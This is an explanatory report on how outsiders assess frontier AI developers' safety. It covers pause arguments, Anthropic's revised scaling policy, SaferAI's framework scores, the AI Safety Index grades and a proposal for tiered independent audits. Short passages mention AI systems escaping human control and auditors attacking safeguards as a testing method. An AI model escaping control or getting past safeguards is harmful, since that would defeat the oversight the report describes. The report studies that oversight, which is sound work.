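Share prices would not fill the gap. They reflect the profits investors expect, and most of the harm from a pandemic or large cyberattack would fall on people who own no shares in the developer responsible. Large technology companies also earn much of their money from other products, so their share prices would reveal little about one AI model.

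The regulators' score is the easiest to copy because it does not require a probability. An AI version could include how many people use a developer's models, how much work its internal agents do, and which cloud providers it shares with rivals. A regulator could use the score to decide which developers to examine first, though it would not give a developer's share of the risk in percentage points.

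The part of the score that measures how hard a bank is to replace would need care. A bank is more dangerous if others cannot easily take over its services, because its failure would interrupt those services. For misuse of AI, a model that is easily replaced has a smaller marginal risk, but it is not necessarily harmless, as the example of three equal developers shows.

### Would one company's pause make the world safer?

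Anthropic justifies version 3 by arguing that the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused alone. The developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

In the illustration, if A, B and C are substitutes, A's pause cuts the total risk from 2% to 1%. The world becomes less safe only if the pause pushes B's or C's risk above 2%, so B's would have to more than double or C's more than quadruple. If the three failed independently, the combined risk from B and C would have to rise from about 1.5% to more than 3.47%. These are large increases, and anyone who argues that a pause would make the world less safe should explain what would cause them.

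The argument for continuing is much stronger when the developers are equal substitutes. One company's pause then doesn't reduce the total risk, so the pause is harmful if it increases a rival's risk even slightly. Unfortunately, every company in that position can make the same argument.

Rivals might become riskier because they gained A's customers, money and staff, or because no careful competitor remained to set an example. They might also become safer: if B was rushing its tests only to keep up with A, it might test its models more thoroughly once A stopped. If that brought B's risk down to 0.5%, the pause would reduce risk by 1.5 percentage points instead of one. Anthropic estimates neither effect in the policy.

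A company could also take smaller steps than a full pause, such as strengthening one safeguard or delaying one release while its research continues. These steps would harm its competitive position much less, so Anthropic's argument is a weaker reason to reject them than to reject a full pause.

### Changed promises and self-reported risks

Anthropic (2026) said it wanted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commitment offers weak protection if a company can rewrite it when it becomes burdensome, even if the company gives a reasonable explanation.

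Anthropic replies, in part, that lists of required controls for future models proved too rigid, so it now asks what a developer would have to show about its risks. Its Roadmap is meant to keep some of the old pressure by giving staff public goals that are difficult but achievable. A promise a company will never keep has little value either, but the new flexibility leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own argument is strong enough.

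For example, version 3.4 clarified that a constant or slowing rate of overall progress would not meet the threshold for automated research, even if AI had made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic explained that the threshold is for the start of rapid self-improvement and has been hard to define. The revision took effect a week before the August report's coverage date. Crossing the threshold can trigger an external review and the promises about competitors.

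Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change a threshold, or work around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. He accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

He is more favourable about the Risk Reports. He was sceptical at first but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. ai.rud.is likewise found the accounts of incidents more useful than the ratings. Both responses are good evidence that a company's own report can contain useful information as well as reassurance.

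However, even a candid company can report only what it has noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic failed to notice that its filters for dangerous biology were not blocking requests from about 50,000 outside contractors, who had about 133 million exchanges with the models during that period. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. A later review of the transcripts that Anthropic had kept found no sign of worrying misuse. A marginal analysis also requires Anthropic to judge its competitors' safeguards, which it can see far less well than its own.

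## SaferAI's scoring of twelve published safety frameworks

Anyone can read the safety frameworks that Anthropic's competitors publish, even though Anthropic can't see their internal practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It scored each framework from 0% to 100%, and the median was 18%.

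All the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had rated AI companies before. Its 2024 ratings drew on everything the companies had published, including research papers. By July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on a new round of ratings, SaferAI was scoring frameworks on 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues published their study in December 2025 and later revised it. They scored only the frameworks because these contain formal commitments, and because large companies publish far more than small ones.

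The scores measure what companies promise, so adding them up would not give an estimate of industry-wide risk, and a score of 34% does not mean a company is twice as safe as one that scores 17%.

### Where the criteria come from

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) combines methods from older industries with practices that AI companies already used. It divides risk management into four parts. The first three are standard steps: identification (finding risks), analysis and evaluation (comparing them with a limit), and treatment (reducing them). The fourth, governance, covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that staff carry them out.

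In risk analysis, a company first states its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues give the example of less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. The company then pairs a measure of danger with a measure of protection. For instance, if a model passes a certain score on a hacking test, fewer than 1% of attempts to get past its safeguards may succeed. The company has to explain why meeting that target would keep the risk within its tolerance, and pause if it can't meet it.

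Published frameworks rarely state a risk tolerance in measurable terms, so readers can't tell how much risk a company would accept after applying its safeguards.

### How the scoring works

Stelling and colleagues divided the four parts into 65 criteria and gave each part a quarter of the total score. Within each part, they gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on every criterion, which made 780 scores. For each score, they published any relevant quotations from the framework, their reasons and suggestions for improvement. This material runs to more than 100,000 words.

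A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice, 25% if it covers the practice partially, 50% if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 75% if it gives substantial detail. The other possible scores are 10%, 90% and 100%. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than optional ones such as "we may consider".

One researcher initially scored three of the parts, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Because the reviewers started from existing scores, the process can't show how closely independent scorers would agree.

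### Scoring a stated risk tolerance

One criterion asks whether a company has described its risk tolerance for every risk it covers, at least in words. Four of the scores show how the scale works:

| Company | What its framework contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Six outcomes to prevent, such as "widespread economic damage" from large-scale fraud | 75% |
| xAI | A figure for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but nothing for loss of control | 50% |
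| Amazon | No stated tolerance, but thresholds for abilities that could cause "severe public safety risks" | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds at which models may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm", which it does not define | 10% |

Meta lost marks partly because it didn't say how much economic damage would count as widespread, but its 75% still looks generous. The scorers were looking for an explicit tolerance, and they describe Meta's as implicit, as they do Amazon's. One of Amazon's thresholds is a model that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is about as specific as some of Meta's outcomes, so another careful reader might have scored the two companies closer together. The quotations are public, so readers can check the scores against them.

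Two related criteria are whether the company attaches probabilities to its risk tolerance and whether it expresses both probability and severity in numbers. Meta scored 10% on the first, for saying it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks, and 0% on the second. Its average across the three criteria was 28%.

The criterion in the table counts for about 2.3% of a company's overall score, so the 65-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind amounts to about 1.5 points overall, more than Meta's one-point overall lead.

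### Results

The twelve companies include some that do not compete at the frontier, such as G42 in the United Arab Emirates, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Magic, which develops AI for software engineering.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
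| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
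| **Median** | **20%** | **21%** | **16%** | **17%** | **18%** |
| **Peer ceiling** | **75%** | **54%** | **47%** | **28%** | **51%** |

Risk treatment had the highest median score and risk identification the lowest, but the four medians were close together. The top scores in each area varied more. Anthropic reached 49% in governance, while no company scored above 28% in risk analysis and evaluation, which Stelling and colleagues consider the weakest area across the industry.

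No company scored above 10% for looking for unidentified kinds of risk. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated programme for this, but OpenAI later dropped the programme. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they were doing or hoped to do. Only Anthropic clearly had an executive whose job was to oversee these risks. Companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with most scoring at least 50%.

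### What the peer ceiling shows

Stelling and colleagues estimated how well a company could score by combining practices already written into the published frameworks. They took the highest score any company received on each criterion, applied their usual weights, and called the result the peer ceiling. A company at this ceiling would score 75% in governance. Its practices would include G42's risk committee of senior managers, OpenAI's safety advisory group, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and NVIDIA's regular safety drills.

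The overall ceiling of 51% is almost three times the median, which suggests that many low scores reflect companies' choices. If OpenAI can publish the duties of a safety advisory group, Google DeepMind probably can too. Companies can also borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators. Risk analysis may be harder to improve by copying. For example, no company has published a fully numerical risk tolerance that others could adopt.

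However, the published ceiling of 28% for risk analysis appears to be too low. It equals OpenAI's own score, but OpenAI did not score best on every criterion. For example, Meta scored 75% on describing a risk tolerance, while OpenAI scored 50%. Combining the best scores on each criterion, as the study's definition requires, gives about 39% for risk analysis and about 54% overall. Risk analysis would still have the lowest ceiling of the four parts, but that ceiling would be 22 points above the median instead of 11. Companies could therefore learn more from one another about risk analysis than the published figures suggest.

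A high best score on a criterion shows that some company was willing to put a practice in writing, but not that the practice works or would suit another company. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these five could learn from the others, but also that companies may find it easier to publish a promise when they are under less pressure to carry it out.

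### Other industries as the benchmark

Stelling and colleagues judge AI companies by standards that other industries have had decades to develop. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and call their benchmark aspirational. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect AI frameworks to provide the same assurance as risk management elsewhere. They also argue that older industries improved by learning from accidents, but some AI disasters could be irreversible, so AI companies may need to plan further ahead.

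The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) offers some outside support for borrowing from these industries. It describes risk management standards from fields such as aviation and medical devices as tried and tested. It finds AI-specific standards less suitable for frontier models, because they predate general-purpose AI and their publishers update them less often than companies update their frameworks.

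But AI developers can copy another industry's standards only where the methods exist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), there are no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk, linking a model's abilities to those levels or choosing suitable safeguards. Low scores in risk analysis therefore partly reflect gaps in the science. The benchmark is fairer for governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit team without new science.

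The benchmark is also SaferAI's own, and three of its authors, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, worked on the scoring study. Stelling and colleagues defend the benchmark by noting that many of its criteria match practices that had broad support in an earlier survey of experts, and that some resemble provisions in the EU's code of practice.

### Promises and practice

A company with strong safeguards and a short framework could score lower than one with weak safeguards and a detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. They think a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

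Four companies' frameworks understated what they were prepared to accept from outside evaluators. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let such evaluators write their reports without interference, but the four that took part in METR's joint assessment later let METR publish its conclusions without their approval.

Companies can also do less than they promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

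Even a promise that a company keeps may achieve little. The study gives credit for defining a capability threshold, but a company could set that threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also hire an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detecting either problem would require internal documents and evidence about how well safeguards work. Scorecards that also grade conduct can reach different results, and some rank Google DeepMind above Meta.

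### The weights and SaferAI's work for G42

The choice to give each of the four parts a quarter of the total affects the ranking. Ziosi and colleagues left governance out of their survey of risk management to keep it manageable. If Stelling and colleagues had also left it out and weighted the other three parts equally, OpenAI would have come first with 33% and Anthropic second with 29%. G42 would have fallen from third to fifth.

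The study's figures are also slightly inconsistent. For risk analysis, OpenAI scores 28% and Meta 27% in the main table, but OpenAI scores 25% and Meta 30% in an appendix. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little.

The finding that scores are low is much more secure. No company reached 50% in any of the four parts, so no weighting of them could raise a company's total above 49%.

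SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which creates a conflict of interest. Advisers who know what the scorers look for can help a company provide it, and SaferAI has a reason to think well of its own advice. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, and readers can check the quotations behind G42's scores, but they don't say whether anyone who advised G42 also scored it. Excluding G42 would lower the peer ceiling by only about 1.5 points, because other companies matched or came close to most of its best scores.

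### Frameworks that have changed

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues rescored both. They found that several commitments had become weaker or vaguer:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Committed to having outsiders test its safeguards | Says it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
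| xAI | Committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases | Says it "may" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI progress "substantially accelerating" | Compares progress with "historical rates", without a figure |
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that could review decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

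These changes lowered the companies' scores on the affected criteria. A company may have good reasons for them, and may even have improved its internal practice while simplifying its public document. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

California's fines for breaking a framework may also encourage vaguer wording, because a company can hardly break a commitment that says only what it "may" do. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability, but reply that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability.

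Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The revised study mentions version 3 but does not score it. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, reported that fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. SaferAI's scores are best read as a record of what the twelve companies had promised by late 2025.

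## The AI Safety Index and other company scorecards

SaferAI scored only what companies had written in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers what companies have done, as far as outsiders can tell. In the fourth edition, from July 2026, the institute graded nine companies on a scale from A to F, and the highest overall grade was a C+.

### From evidence to grade

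The Index has 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain covers tests for dangerous abilities, and the current harms domain covers benchmark results, privacy, incidents and military use. The safety frameworks domain takes its structure and some of its evidence from SaferAI. The existential safety domain covers plans for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The governance and accountability domain includes legal structure and whistleblowing, and the sixth domain is information sharing.

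Institute staff gather evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. For this edition, they stopped gathering evidence on 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how they handle whistleblowers and who tests their models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

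Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in each of the domains closest to their own field. The Future of Life Institute describes what each letter means. In governance, for instance, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels", and an F means the company has no credible system. But the institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one expert may give the most weight to a company's legal structure and another to how it treats whistleblowers.

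The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on. It averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with ten. The institute publishes the evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't trace how a particular fact changed a grade. SaferAI, by contrast, gave its reasons for every score.

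### An example: whistleblowing policies

Employees may be the first to learn that a company has broken its own safety rules, so one indicator measures the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy. Institute staff checked each policy against 29 items, based mostly on international standards and EU law, and scored each item from 0 to 10. One item is whether the company confirms within seven days that it has received a report. OpenAI scored 10 on this and every other company scored 0. Staff also gave a 0 where they found no information.

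| Group of items | Number of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Training, records and checks on the system | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reports about AI safety | 4 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| **Overall** | **29** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** |

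xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. The overall score is the average of the five groups, so each item on AI safety counts for twice as much as each item on reporting channels.

Small differences in these scores mean little. For example, Google scored 10 on all four AI safety items, but the published table lists its score for the group as 9. Correcting this would raise its overall score to about 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's.

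The experts graded each company's governance by considering the score alongside the company's legal structure, how much of its policy is public and how it has treated whistleblowers in practice. Anthropic received a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Google's policy scored almost the same as Anthropic's, so the gap between their grades must come from the other evidence or from the experts' judgement.

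Meta scored lower because of conduct that a scorecard based only on written policies would not have covered. It had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

The governance grade then makes up a sixth of the overall score. Raising it by a whole letter would add about 0.17 points.

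### Results in July 2026

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
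| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Existential safety was the weakest domain. The experts found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for controlling much more capable AI, and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

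In risk assessment, no company had reported a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, although Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model. No company had reported an independent review of its safety tests either.

The scores fall into three widely separated groups (the top three companies, Meta, and the other five), but some letter grades depend on rounding. The institute appears to round down, so a company gets a grade only if its score reaches the value for that letter. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B- and OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given them those grades, and the headline that no company did better than a C+ would have been wrong.

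### Earlier editions

The first edition, in late 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic received a C, the other five received a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index* covered seven companies. Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Over the following year, Anthropic gained 0.02 points, OpenAI 0.18 and Google DeepMind 0.25, while xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Between the institute's December 2025 edition and July 2026, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and only Meta's rose.

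Part of the change may come from the Index itself. It grew from 33 to 37 indicators between the two July editions, with additions including military use and companies' responses to serious incidents. Only four of the seven experts who graded in 2026 had also graded in July 2025. A change of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence that a company has changed.

### The weakened commitments reported in July 2026

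In July 2026 NPR stations carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which reported on the July edition of the Index. The finding that companies had weakened their commitments came from the institute's evidence and the experts' comments. The institute did not calculate what share of all promises had become weaker.

According to the finding, four of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic made its pledge depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and one expert judged that Meta had retreated too.

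These four companies also have the four highest overall grades. The lower-graded Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no safety framework, so they had no comparable pledge to weaken. A scorecard that counted only broken or weakened promises would therefore favor companies that made none.

The change in the companies' wording is easy to confirm because old and new versions of most frameworks are public, but its effect is harder to judge. One expert argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", though the Index doesn't measure how much one company's policy influences another's.

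### Scorecards for White House commitments and transparency

In 2025 other researchers scored companies against voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. Fifteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the eight commitments on safety, security and trust in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what all sixteen companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

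The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average score for that commitment was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company's security was poor, or that it was good but the company had said nothing about it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures openness more directly. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about topics such as their training data, the computing power they use and how people use their models. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

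The fall happened partly because the researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The scores alone are also weak evidence of safety, because a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in great detail.

### The need for an agreed list of practices

SaferAI used 65 criteria, the Future of Life Institute uses 37 indicators, the White House study used eight commitments, and the transparency index uses 100 indicators. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but second in the AI Safety Index. Both results can be right because the scorecards measure different things, but a company can advertise whichever one makes it look best. With an agreed list of recommended practices, outsiders could ask every company which of them it follows and how it knows that it does.

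Researchers at MIT have assembled material for such a list. They took 13 frameworks for reducing AI risk, published between 2023 and 2025, and extracted 831 mitigations, meaning actions intended to make a harm less likely or less severe. They sorted the mitigations into four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | What it covers | One of its subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Who makes decisions and who can challenge them | Whistleblower reporting and protection |
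| Technical and security | Safeguards built into models and computer systems | Model and infrastructure security |
| Operational process | How an organisation tests, releases and monitors its systems | Staged deployment |
| Transparency and accountability | What an organisation discloses and lets outsiders examine | Third-party system access |

The researchers found that the frameworks often used the same term for different things. "Red teaming", for example, usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but the frameworks differed on who should do it and how it reduces risk. Two companies could both truthfully claim to do it after very different amounts of work. A usable list would have to define each practice precisely enough for two assessors to agree on whether a company follows it.

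The MIT group also plans to measure how organisations respond to AI risks. Each entry in the database shows that a framework recommends a practice, but not that any company follows it or that it works. Someone would still have to choose which of the 831 mitigations matter most for frontier developers, and then collect evidence from each company.

### What scorecards can't show

A scorecard based on public evidence often treats practices a company hasn't disclosed as if they didn't exist. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy, but it has not published the policy and did not answer the institute's questions, and it scored 0.5 out of 10. Google has not published a full policy either, but it described its rules in the questionnaire and scored 5.6. Google's policy may well be better, but the scores can't establish that, because part of the difference comes from the fact that Google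 answered the questions.

The alternative is to leave out whatever companies keep secret. The Future of Life Institute leaves out spending on security for model weights, for example, because companies rarely disclose it. This avoids giving a careful company an undeserved zero, but it removes one of the most important safeguards from the grade.

Nobody checks the answers companies give, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Some answers are more believable than others. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after it had begun using the model widely within the company, and a company has little reason to invent an answer like that. Google DeepMind's statement that its payments to outside testers never depend on their conclusions is more flattering and would need checking against the contracts.

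A company can also improve its disclosure without improving its practice. In July 2025 the institute advised four companies to publish their full whistleblowing policies, among other steps that could raise their scores with "relatively modest effort". Anthropic has since published one. Publication helps outsiders hold the company to its rules, but if those rules already existed, they gave employees no new protection. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B over the same year, so the experts did not simply reward the document.

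Some indicators are only loosely related to managing risk. Under information sharing, companies get credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could oppose such a ban and still test its models carefully.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Experts with other views might weigh the same evidence differently. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

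Mistral's objection explains only part of its result. Z.ai also releases the weights of its leading model, yet it scored 0.94 on a Stanford benchmark of how often models refuse harmful requests, while Mistral scored 0.40. A company that releases weights can also publish a safety framework.

Like SaferAI's scores, the grades do not measure risk. A company with weak models and hardly any safeguards might pose less danger than a more careful company with the world's most capable model.

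### The case for scorecards

Scorecards are still worth having because they cover companies that would not agree to a closer inspection. METR's joint assessment covered four companies that volunteered. The Future of Life Institute did not need permission to publish its grades, and it graded nine companies, including four that ignored its questions.

Scorecards are also cheap to produce, because the experts on the institute's panel volunteer their time and most of the evidence is already public. The institute can therefore repeat its assessment about twice a year and notice when a company drops a promise or stops answering questions. Because it publishes the evidence, other researchers can correct mistakes or apply their own weights.

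Scorecards may also put some pressure on companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the questionnaire was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He is not a neutral source, though, and participation has not kept growing. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of the eight companies covered by the Index took part in the December 2025 survey. In 2026, five of the nine companies covered took part, and xAI had stopped answering.

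The most useful findings in a scorecard may be simple facts, such as that a company has published no safety framework or has removed a pledge to pause. Outsiders can establish these facts with some confidence and ask the company to explain them. Confirming that a company does what it says requires non-public evidence, which an auditor could get only if the company cooperated or a law required it to.

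## A proposal for auditing frontier developers

Financial auditors examine a company's private records and tell outsiders whether its published accounts are reliable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose similar audits of frontier developers' safety and security claims.

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years, mainly on policy, and left in October 2024. In January 2026, when the paper came out, he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes its aim as making outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI does not conduct audits itself. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff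 and two years of work.

One funder, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes standards that auditors could use to assess developers. The paper's 48 authors include two people from that company and staff from METR and Apollo Research, which could carry out audits. They know the work well, but some of their organisations could gain from a larger market for audits.

### What an audit would cover

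Brundage and colleagues define an audit as both verifying a company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. A company could easily pass verification alone by making only a weak but true claim, such as that it had thought about safety before a release.

The auditor must be independent of the company and have extensive, secure access to non-public information. The experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index don't have that access, and a company's internal audit team is not independent.

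The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best. It concentrates on those that keep their model weights private, so it fits companies such as Mistral and Z.ai less well. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- People misusing AI, for example to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons.
- AI systems behaving in harmful ways that nobody intended, including escaping human control.
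- Thieves or saboteurs getting at model weights, research or customers' data.
- Harm that arises from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered every case except those involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little damage, such as invented citations in a book. This shows that the list fits past incidents, but it is weaker evidence that the list covers catastrophes that have not happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

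### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the public chatbot, while a riskier model runs inside the company with broader permissions.
- The company later gives the same model a new tool or relaxes a filter, so the version in use no longer matches the one the auditor examined.
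- Each part is safe by itself but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm when other software has it carry out a long series of steps.
- The public product has strong security, but a thief can reach the stored model weights and run the model without its safeguards.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors would examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters partly because training a large model takes a lot of computing. If a company cannot account for how its chips have been used, it may have a poor understanding of its own activities or may be hiding something. Governance covers who makes decisions, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

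### Four levels of assurance

Because some audits can establish much more than others, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with the option of turning off some filters; its chains of thought; signed statements and a few internal documents | Run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try to get past the safeguards and interview key staff |
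| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of the main systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents | Repeat some of the company's tests, attack its safeguards more thoroughly, and compare its policies with what staff do |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, including its weights and training data; any system, process or decision | Monitor models and computing use continuously, and review major decisions as the company makes them |
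| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at AAL-3, with records across the company's infrastructure that would reveal tampering | Inspect hardware and sites at short notice, use several independent teams and offer rewards to whistleblowers |

An AAL-1 audit can find obvious gaps in a company's safeguards and dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. For example, the auditors might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They take most of the company's statements on trust, and their conclusions soon go out of date.

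At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can find carelessness, gaps between policy and practice, and test results the company picked because they looked good. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment, including undisclosed large training runs. It could fail if somebody compromised the monitoring or if several parties colluded. AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume that the company will take every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the inspections that support arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

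As of January 2026, the best outside assessments had reached only AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first to reach that level. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might be defined as those that had a system less than three months behind the best within the past year.

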